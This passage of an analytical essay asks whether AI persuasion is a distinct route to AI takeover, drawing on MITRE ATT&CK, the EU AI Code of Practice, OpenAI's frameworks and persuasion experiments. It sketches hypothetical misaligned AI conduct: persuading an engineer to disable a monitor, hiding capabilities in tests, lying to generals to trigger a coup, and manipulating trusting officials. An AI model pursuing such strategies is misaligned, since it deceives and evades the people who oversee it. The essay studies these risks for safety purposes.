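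The quoted descriptions of the remaining nine don't mention manipulation. In several of these, an AI system causes a disaster by doing its job badly or too zealously. One security system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure in pursuit of "perfect security", and a military system misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones. Neither needs to persuade anyone. The quotations for some of the extinction scenarios describe only the outcome, or start when the AI system is ready to release its weapons, so they don't show how the system reached that point.

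These scenarios don't support the claim that persuasion is used along every route, but they fit the narrower claim that it is often useful to an AI system that is deliberately seeking power and still needs things from people. But two in twelve is a poor guide to how common this would be. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, and they probably lost some scenarios in which AI systems gain influence slowly, because they kept only outcomes whose cost they could estimate.

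### How MITRE ATT&CK classifies social engineering

MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of hackers' methods that inspired DISARM, has no attack stage called persuasion. Like DISARM, it groups techniques under tactics, which here are goals such as getting into a network or stealing data. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists version 20, released on 13 October, as current. That version contains 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on organisations' computer systems.

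Manipulation appears under several of the tactics. An attacker may begin with reconnaissance, where *Phishing for Information* (2020) covers deceptive messages that get people to reveal passwords or other useful facts. The hacking group ZIRCONIUM targeted presidential campaign staff this way. The next goal might be initial access, which an attacker can gain through *Phishing* (2020), for example by emailing a malicious attachment. The recipient then has to open it, which comes under execution as *User Execution* (2018), though MITRE notes that this can happen at other phases too. That entry also covers users who haven't been deceived. The group LAPSUS$, for example, recruited employees and contractors of the companies it was attacking to hand over their credentials and approve login requests.

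Once inside, attackers can use one employee's account to deceive colleagues, who have good reason to trust it. *Internal Spearphishing* (2019) covers this under lateral movement, the goal of spreading through a network. At the end of an attack, a fraudster may get someone to send money by impersonating an executive, which *Financial Theft* (2023) covers under the tactic of impact.

In April 2026 MITRE also created a general entry, *Social Engineering* (2026), for password resets and similar actions that attackers talk people into while leaving few technical traces. MITRE placed it under the stealth tactic, with impersonation and email spoofing as subtypes. Stealth is a reasonable place for the entry, since an action taken by an authorised user looks normal. But a password reset can also be how the attacker gets in, so a single tactic doesn't fit very well. Phishing keeps its own entries under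 other tactics, even though MITRE describes all phishing as social engineering delivered electronically.

ATT&CK's structure shows that defenders can take manipulation seriously without treating it as a separate kind of attack. It is weaker evidence that persuasion is more of an enabler than hacking is, because MITRE also lists the exploitation of software flaws as a technique for lateral movement, alongside internal spearphishing. ATT&CK's tactics are goals, so no method could be one of them. ATT&CK also covers only attacks on computer systems. It excludes propaganda campaigns that never touch a victim's network, and analysts built DISARM for such campaigns. A list of takeover routes would have to cover both kinds of attack.

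### Planning, money and deception are cross-cutting too

A critic might say the enabler view is true but trivial. Any route would require an AI system to plan, and money would help on most of them. Deception, which has its own entry in the list by Shevlane and colleagues, would be useful almost everywhere. If all of these are enablers, there seems to be no reason to single out persuasion.

There is some evidence that planning, the ability to link steps together, can matter more than skill at any particular kind of step, including those that involve people. The AI company Anthropic used ATT&CK to analyse attackers who had misused AI. A cyber espionage campaign that the company disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as attackers with medium scores. The campaign stood out because the attackers had an AI agent orchestrate it.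 However, this is a single campaign, and it was run by humans.

Defenders of the enabler view can accept most of this, since they don't claim that persuasion is unique. Planning is an enabler too, but persuasion gets special attention because people have proposed it as a separate route, while nobody talks about a "planning takeover".

Persuasion also differs from planning in how people can defend against it. An AI system can plan without involving anyone, so the main defences are to monitor the system or limit what it can do. Persuasion requires another person, who can refuse, ask a colleague or report the conversation. MITRE ATT&CK recommends training people to confirm requests through a separate channel, such as a phone call or a meeting. This would not stop a plan that no human had to approve.

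Money is a resource, not a capability, and an AI system could get it by persuading, hacking or working. Financial institutions can also trace and freeze money, which they can't do with trust. Deception is harder to separate from persuasion because the two overlap. But an AI system can deceive its developers by hiding what it can do in a test, without asking anyone for anything, and it can persuade someone with entirely true arguments. This is a good reason to keep separate entries for deception and persuasion, but anyone estimating risk should avoid counting a successful lie under both.

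These replies justify listing persuasion as a separate enabler, but they don't show that it is the most important one. Anthropic's evidence gives at least as much reason to rank planning first.

### Who is responsible for an enabler

The more practical objection is that if persuasion is listed under every route, no team may take responsibility for testing it. A company's cybersecurity team looks for software flaws, and its biosecurity team tests what a model knows about pathogens. Each may assume that somebody else is checking whether the model can talk a technician into granting it access. A separate heading, like the one Google DeepMind gives manipulation, makes this less likely.

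One reply is that a team could be responsible for persuasion tests even if persuasion is treated as a capability and not as a separate route. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test for each dangerous capability and to use the results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Defenders can also assign responsibility by step. ATT&CK's entry for social engineering recommends extra verification before a help desk resets a password or someone approves access for an app. It also suggests looking for password resets and role changes soon after a message or call, especially if the request came from an unexpected person or was approved outside working hours. A help desk manager can be responsible for the first measure and a security team for the second, and neither has to know whether the attacker ultimately wants money, military secrets or a pathogen.

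Stix and colleagues extend this approach to the organisations that deploy AI systems. They recommend giving a system only the resources and permissions its task requires, and planning for the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. In their example, an organisation has to decide whether an AI email assistant may ask its user for extra permissions. If it can't ask, they think the risk that it will manipulate the user into granting them is probably low, so the defence doesn't depend on the user being hard to fool.

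Assigning responsibility by step works best where an organisation already has a procedure to strengthen. Even there it leaves gaps, since preventive controls can't easily stop internal spearphishing, which relies on ordinary system features, according to MITRE ATT&CK. The approach works much less well when a head of government confides in an AI adviser, because there may be no request to verify and no one with the authority to insist on a second opinion. It is also hard to apply to public opinion, because no one is, or in a democracy should be, in charge of what the public believes.

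If a new model is noticeably more persuasive than the last, every step that relies on human judgement becomes weaker at the same time. The help desk manager might see a few more suspicious calls and the laboratory supplier a few more plausible orders, with neither having reason to suspect a general change. Someone would need to compare their reports to see the combined risk, but an organisation that assigns responsibility only by step has not given anyone that job.

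## Listing persuasion twice, or leaving it off the list

A company can combine the two views by listing persuasion as both a capability and a separate danger. The capability entry is a reminder for each team to check whether a model could talk someone into helping at a particular step, while one team is responsible for the danger entry and watches for the model becoming more persuasive in general. The European Union's code of practice for developers of advanced AI follows this approach. In 2025, OpenAI instead removed persuasion from the list of dangers it formally tracks.

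### The two lists in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra legal duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The European Commission describes *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that helps companies show they are meeting their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing the Act's duties on these models with fines.

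The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, puts persuasion on two lists. The first includes 14 capabilities that are sources of systemic risk, meaning that they could, alone or in combination, lead to large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The fourth is the ability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", listed alongside offensive cyber skills, weapons skills and long-horizon planning. The second list covers propensities, or tendencies, and includes using capabilities in harmful ways, with manipulation and deception as the examples. A developer therefore has to ask both whether a model can manipulate people and whether it is inclined to.

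The second list contains four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets can be whole populations or a few people who make high-stakes decisions, and the means can be persuasion, deception or personalised messages. Samwald and colleagues are particularly concerned about long conversations and about influence that people can't reasonably detect.

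The Code lists persuasion, cyber and weapons skills both as sources of risk and as risks, but it lists planning and self-replication only as sources. Persuasion therefore has the same standing as cyberattack and weapons, and a higher one than planning, which is roughly what people who see persuasion as a separate route to takeover want. This is compatible with all three abilities contributing to other kinds of harm.

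The entry for loss of control is closer to the enabler view. It covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes, but not persuasion or manipulation. A model that won a minister's trust with accurate but one-sided advice might not be deceiving anyone in the ordinary sense, so a developer who read only this entry could miss this risk. The general list of sources should prevent that, because it applies to every risk.

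That general list may matter more for takeover than the harmful manipulation heading. The heading covers risks from "enabling" manipulation, a word also used in the weapons and cyber entries. The word most naturally suggests a model that helps a person manipulate others. Google DeepMind similarly places its manipulation threshold under misuse. A model that manipulated people for its own purposes could arguably fit the heading too, but most developers would probably consider it under loss of control.

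### From a source to a scenario

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is much better than its predecessor at winning people's trust. Under the Code, the developer would work through roughly these steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer draws up a list of large-scale harms the model might cause, taking its capabilities and propensities into account. It then adds the four compulsory risks, even if its own analysis didn't turn them up.
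2. **Write scenarios for each risk.** Under loss of control, the model might persuade an engineer to switch off a monitoring system. Under harmful manipulation, a political group might use it to mislead voters in private conversations.
3. **Test and model.** The developer tests the model, for example through simulations or studies with human participants, and works out the pathways by which each harm might come about. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
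4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer compares the results with tiers that it has set in advance, leaves a safety margin, and judges each risk separately as well as the overall risk.
5. **Act on the decision.** If a risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards or restricts the model, and then repeats the assessment.

The two entries for persuasion have different effects here. As a source, persuasion is an input to the second step's scenarios for any risk, so one set of persuasion tests could inform the estimates for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control.

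Listing persuasion as a risk has its main effect in the fourth step. For most risks, a developer may use another standard if tiers are unsuitable. Samwald and colleagues don't allow this for the four compulsory risks, which must have measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. If persuasion were listed only as a source of risk, a developer could test it thoroughly without ever saying how much persuasive ability would be too much.

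### What double listing gains and costs

The main advantage of listing persuasion twice is that a scenario is less likely to be left out of every category. The cyber team can handle a model that deceives a help desk to steal data, treating persuasion as a source, and the manipulation team can handle one that helps someone mislead an electorate without breaking into anything. A list with only one entry for persuasion would cover one of these cases well and the other badly.

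A developer could still miss some scenarios even with persuasion listed twice. For example, millions of people might gradually come to rely on AI assistants for their political opinions. This doesn't fit well under harmful manipulation, because nobody targeted these people, or under loss of control, because the developer could still shut the assistants down. A careful developer might catch it in the first step, an open-ended search for risks whose suggested examples include risks to democratic processes and from concentration of power.

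The drawback is that one scenario can appear under several headings. The invented takeover described earlier began with a deceived technician and ended with the surrender of national leaders. A developer could reasonably file it under any of the Code's four compulsory risks. A developer that included it in all four estimates and then added them up would count one catastrophe four times.

Samwald and colleagues derived the four risks from broader types, such as risks to safety and to public security, which they acknowledge overlap in some cases. They require a judgement about overall risk but leave each developer to explain how it reaches one. The problem may be harder to notice when the estimates are in words. Four ratings of "moderate" look like four separate reasons for concern, even if the same scenario is behind all of them.

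A developer can avoid double counting by estimating the risk from each scenario under only one heading and mentioning the scenario under the others. This requires someone to compare the scenarios across teams.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's approach has changed. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, the 2023 version had a category for persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons, model autonomy and "unknown unknowns". It rated models from low to critical, and a model would be critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI could not release a model while its risk remained high, or continue training one while its risk remained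 critical.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the persuasion category. Its three "tracked" categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. One is severity, which OpenAI sets at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

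OpenAI gave several reasons for the change. It thinks many of the problems of AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and it supports technical standards and state laws that help people find out where content came from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it also deals with the problem through its rules for how models should behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. It also said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

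There is a sensible case for leaving persuasion off the list, because a framework that can stop a release should probably be short, and persuasive ability is harder to condemn than the ability to make a pathogen. Fortune (2025) cited Cornell and MIT research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. Such a chatbot would score high on a test of persuasive skill. Fortune also reported criticism that the change made compulsory testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

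OpenAI didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. The answer seems to depend on the kind of persuasion. The table applies the criteria to two cases, and the judgements in the last two columns are debatable.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | AI-written election propaganda | An AI adviser that gains control of a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Path to some harm is clear, path to severe harm less so | Possible to describe, but without precedent |
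| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Partly, through changes in opinion | Hardly, since no safe test comes close to it |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Rarely | Quite possibly |
| Net new | Not achievable at that scale or cost, or by that actor, with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, except for scale and cost | Yes |
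| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot feasibly remedy | Usually neither | Possibly irremediable |

OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion off its list looks reasonable for propaganda, the subject of most of its explanation. It looks weaker for takeover, where the main reason persuasion doesn't qualify is that nobody knows how to measure the danger. OpenAI created a second tier, called research categories, partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. The tier is also for capabilities that do no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards against other dangers, which is close to a description of an enabler. OpenAI left persuasion out of this tier too, though it arguably qualifies on both grounds, since it could undermine human oversight, one of the safeguards OpenAI suggests against a misaligned model.

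The framework still covers some kinds of manipulation under other names. "Long-range autonomy", one of the research categories, is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Another, "undermining safeguards", includes deception. The framework therefore covers a model that tricks an employee during an attack, but no category clearly covers a model that spends months becoming an executive's most trusted adviser.

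### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz had considered the persuasion category one of the best things about the 2023 framework, and he objected strongly to its removal. He agrees with OpenAI that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion. But he doesn't think society could deal with a model that met the old critical threshold, even if people knew it was coming and had tried to prepare. In his view, the purpose of a preparedness framework is to track dangers long before they become problems.

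He suspects that persuasion failed the last criterion, that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He traces this criterion to Meta and sees some sense in it, because there is less need to prevent a harm in advance if people can deal with it after it starts. But he argues that people might be unable to stop or undo persuasion, because they "would be persuaded not to". Voters who have been misled about a tax can change their minds when the bill arrives, but officials who trust an AI adviser may rely on the adviser itself to judge whether criticism of it is fair.

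Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's concerns about persuasion "mundane and reversible", and he doesn't expect the threat to stay that way. He says a model at the critical level could presumably convince people that it wasn't, and might convince other AI systems too. If he is right, developers should start testing early, while they can still trust their judgement of the results.

The wording of the criterion supports him. A harm has to be instantaneous *or* irremediable, so slowness alone doesn't disqualify persuasion. OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, which it calls "potentially irremediable" because capabilities might advance in ways that are hard to follow, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. Much of that danger lies in what self-improvement would make possible, and OpenAI could have reasoned about persuasion in the same way.

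His argument is weaker on how persuasive a model would have to be. He thinks the problem of irreversibility begins well below the old critical threshold, but he doesn't say where or offer evidence. OpenAI could reply that it still studies its models' persuasive abilities and can add a category if it learns something alarming. The framework does allow this, but in 2025 OpenAI gave up the threshold it had fixed in advance. If its researchers find a large increase in persuasive ability, the framework no longer determines what the company must do.

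### Two OpenAI lists in 2026

Manipulation returned to an OpenAI framework in May 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document explains how OpenAI meets its obligations under the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and it has the same four categories as the Code, including harmful manipulation. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore lists manipulation in the framework it wrote to comply with the law, but not in the Preparedness Framework, which it wrote for its own purposes.

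The two documents also define severe harm differently. The newer one includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, much less than the older one's threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. The lower threshold might help manipulation qualify, but it was more likely included because the Code requires it.

OpenAI does less about manipulation than about the other three categories. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It gives no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. This seems inconsistent with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers. However, the document is a public summary, and the EU's AI Office, which oversees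 these models, is entitled to see the full framework.

OpenAI thinks that monitoring a model after release may be a better defence against manipulation than testing it beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations, because investigators can look for suspicious patterns of use and close the accounts behind them. Monitoring after release would not help with a model that manipulated the company's own staff before then. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, a report on a 17 July 2026 meeting of the Code's signatories, describes a discussion of a more modest role for evidence from real-world use, in which it could complement tests before release.

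OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion or democratic processes. The Code's definition also mentions high-stakes decision-makers, who matter more in most takeover scenarios. Some cases involving them would come under OpenAI's loss-of-control category, which covers extortion by a model acting autonomously, so an AI system that blackmailed an official would clearly count. The tiers in that category also include deception, but mainly as a way for a model to avoid detection, so they might not cover a system that patiently earned an official's trust.

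The company's list may still change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. The immediate reasons were that OpenAI had concluded its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold.

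OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges safeguards by stage instead of by type of danger. The company confines models to isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against both misuse and misalignment after release. Such safeguards depend less on whether persuasion has its own category. A monitor that reads everything a model sends to employees could catch a manipulative message under any of the classifications, as long as it is set up to look for one.

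## Whether persuasion alone could carry a takeover

All sides of the dispute can agree that an AI system seeking power would probably use persuasion at some point. They disagree about whether it could succeed through persuasion alone, as the sufficiency test requires of a route.

Suppose an AI system can plan and communicate, but can't hack, build weapons or use force itself. To take power, it would have to get through about six links:

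1. It reaches the people it needs and holds their attention.
2. It changes what they believe.
3. They act on the new belief, even at some cost to themselves.
4. They act together, because one voter or one colonel can't do much alone.
5. They overcome those who resist, such as courts, rival politicians and loyal soldiers.
6. The system keeps its power once people understand what has happened.

Researchers have good evidence on the second link and some on the first and third. They have only hints on the fourth and only arguments on the last two.

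### Changing beliefs in one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

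The AI systems beat every group of human persuaders, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

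| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems' lead seems to come from speed. They answered almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The advantage might shrink in a spoken meeting, or if a minister read only the first two lines of a message.

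Other experiments find that AI is good at persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on political issues with 19,145 participants and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, so a system arguing a weak case isn't necessarily at a disadvantage.

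Still, a 13-point shift along a scale does not necessarily turn an opponent into a supporter. Among people who began by opposing the policy in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, against 24–34% after talking to a human. That is a striking result for a 15-minute conversation, but about half of the opponents still did not support the policy, and the participants were volunteers with little at stake.

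### Getting people to listen

All of these experiments guarantee the first link, because the researchers pay people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that guarantee. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

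The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument (0.034). When Velez and colleagues translated this into a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by 1 point, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot seldom made its covert arguments. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never came across the subject. That share would have been higher if the researchers had not intervened. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page.

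Reach can't be the whole explanation, though. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received the arguments moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert remarks were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more of these remarks but were no more persuaded.

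Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they didn't use it any less during the experiment. A company that tried this would therefore risk losing customers, and a misaligned system would risk discovery, since outside auditors could compare its answers with those of an unmodified model.

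This experiment is strong evidence against a takeover in which a popular assistant slips its views into millions of ordinary chats and a population gradually adopts them. It is weaker evidence against a takeover by a system that chooses whom to persuade. Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot restrained so that it wouldn't arouse suspicion, and they changed only its instructions, without training it to persuade. They also chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so the chatbot would probably have been less persuasive on a more partisan one.

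### The sceptics of mass manipulation

The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks AI is generally less persuasive in ordinary life than in experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), he argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these models, so any great power to persuade should be visible by now. In the 2026 US midterm elections, one campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 10,000 voters would produce 170 replies and perhaps 17 to 34 long exchanges.

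Tadepalli also argues from election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate, because many things decide an election and AI-generated advertisements lack the back-and-forth that makes chatbots persuasive. He also cites foreign influence operations. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, but that report dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

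Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At that price, an AI system would still need $48–75 million to win over a million voters.

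Rivals can also counter a system's persuasion. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy beliefs. A system that persuaded the public of something false would therefore have to stop corrections from reaching people or keep rebutting them, probably against other AI systems that were about as persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did not include such an opponent, so each participant heard only one side.

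### How long the effects last and whether people act

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. More of AI's effect has remained in shorter follow-ups. Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment in which they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

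An AI system that needed a majority on a single day could plan around this decay. To rule by consent, it would have to keep persuading people, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated long conversations accumulate or whether each conversation only restores what has faded. Repeating the covert arguments about basic income had little effect, but those arguments were too brief to settle the question.

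There is less evidence about behaviour. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence, even though their firm had raised money for the charity for years. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

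The writer Linch, in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not tell us much about larger ones. This seems right, because a person who gives away part of a windfall risks nothing, while an official who grants an AI system improper authority might lose their career or go to prison. The donation experiment shows that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, but it shows this only for decisions where people have little to lose.

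Misleading people may also be a poor way to recruit them. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations. Talking people out of a conspiracy theory had a large effect on what they wrote, but talking them into one had little effect, even though it had changed their beliefs. If this holds for real posts, an AI system could convince much of a country of a false story without getting people to spread it.

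### Getting people to act together

A movement needs committed members, and AI may not be good at producing them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to make people more or less sure of views they already held on issues such as housing and immigration. The chatbot reduced their confidence for up to 21 days but did not increase it. Persuasion might still help an AI system weaken its opposition, since people who are no longer sure that AI systems should stay under human control are less likely to campaign for it.

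People also respond to what they think others believe. *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people in AI-simulated group chats often adjusted their stated opinions to fit the dominant view. An AI system could easily fake such a majority. But stating an opinion in a chat commits a person to very little, and they may return to their old opinion when they leave.

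Linch gives a more worrying example in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026). Suppose several generals would each support a coup only if the others did. An AI adviser they all trust tells each of them separately that the rest have agreed. Each then commits, which makes the lie true. The adviser has changed only their beliefs about whether the coup will succeed, which is probably much easier than convincing them that a coup is a good idea.

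The scheme could be exposed if two generals talked to each other. Conspirators usually want to hear such a promise from the person making it, and one phone call could be enough. The AI system could prevent this by intercepting calls or imitating voices on the line, but intercepting calls would be hacking, so the takeover would no longer depend on persuasion alone.

### Overcoming resistance and keeping power

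Nobody can run an experiment on the last two links. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing hard power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is arguing against scenarios in which rogue AI overthrows governments by military force, so his doubts apply to weapons and cyber routes at least as much as to persuasion. His doubts give no reason to prefer one heading over another, but they make it less plausible that a persuaded faction could easily overpower the rest of a state.

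A persuaded leader might not need a large faction if machines did the work of soldiers and civil servants. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that the heads of institutions could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone. A president could have such a workforce carry out orders that humans would refuse. An AI system that had persuaded the president would then not need to persuade anyone else. But most of the resistance in this scenario disappears because people have already handed the army's work to machines. Persuasion affects only who controls those machines, so it would achieve very little in a country that hadn't built them.

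An AI system that can only persuade would find it hard to keep power. The people it relies on, such as a figurehead it rules through, can change their minds, lose elections or die. Human rulers have the same problem, and they deal with it by having police and soldiers who obey them. A takeover by persuasion alone could end the same way, with the people the system has persuaded coercing the rest, much as in Kokotajlo's scenario. Otherwise the system would have to get something that people can't take back, such as command of automated weapons, and it would then hold power by force.

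### A few well-placed people

Much of the sceptics' evidence is about electorates, but a takeover might not require persuading one. Linch considers persuasion a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover. It could matter this much because a few people, such as generals, can sometimes commit a whole state. When they are the only targets, the steps from persuasion to takeover look different from those that involve an electorate.

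Powerful people could be easier to reach than voters. An official who uses an AI assistant all day already gives it the attention that a campaign chatbot struggles to get, and raises the relevant subjects unprompted. It also matters less if the persuasive effect fades, because a signature takes a moment and may be hard to undo, and the assistant can return to the subject every day. Some of the coordination would come from the official's orders to subordinates. Resistance would be harder to overcome, however, because powerful people have colleagues, rivals and lawyers who watch for undue influence, and a strange decision by a defence minister attracts more scrutiny than a strange vote.

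It also matters which people the system wins over. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and stop it. These are largely gut estimates, and they concern people using obedient AI, not an AI takeover. But a system that had persuaded only its company's chief executive, the obvious target according to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, would also risk being stopped by the government.

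A calculation with invented figures shows how much reporting matters. Suppose that any of twenty officials could grant what an AI system needs, and that the system has a 5% chance of persuading each one, independently of the others. If refusals have no consequences, it has a 64% chance of persuading at least one. If it approaches the officials one at a time, and one refusal in ten leads to a report that ends the attempt, its chance of success falls to 33%. If officials report half of the approaches they refuse, the chance is just under 10%. This suggests that a state could protect itself fairly well without making any official harder to fool.

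No experiment has yet produced a measured value to replace that 5%. Hackenburg and colleagues measured averages across thousands of online volunteers, and we can't infer much from an average shift of 13 points about whether a particular finance minister will sign a decree. Officials have years of practice with lobbyists and staff to check what they hear. But the volunteers were talking to strangers, and an adviser that has been right about many small things may get less scrutiny on a large one. Testing this by manipulating a serving cabinet would be unethical, so the uncertainty will probably last.

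### Systems stronger than today's

Experiments with current models also can't show what much stronger ones could do. Linch thinks current AI's persuasive ability is within the human range, and stronger in experiments than in the real world. He thinks AI is reasonably likely to become superhuman at persuasion in the near future. By "superhuman" he means meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions, such as being a better diplomat than Zhou Enlai, and not able to hypnotise people.

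Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that a system's persuasive ability should improve at least somewhat as it becomes more intelligent, even if it never learns to manipulate anyone. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to show them truthfully that it is in their interests, and a more intelligent system would be better at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to. For example, a system might, without saying anything false, offer a minister a workable plan for a budget crisis that requires giving the system access to the treasury's accounts. Because the minister's interests are not the same as the public's, such a bargain could suit both parties and still be a disaster for everyone else.

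This argument is convincing for favours but much less so for giving up control. Someone who understood that they were giving up control permanently would want an extraordinary amount in return, and if they didn't understand, the system would again be misleading them. Human limits may also limit further gains in persuasion. If models' current advantage comes from delivering more claims per minute, a model that could deliver ten times as many would soon be limited by how fast people read.

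### Results that would change the estimate

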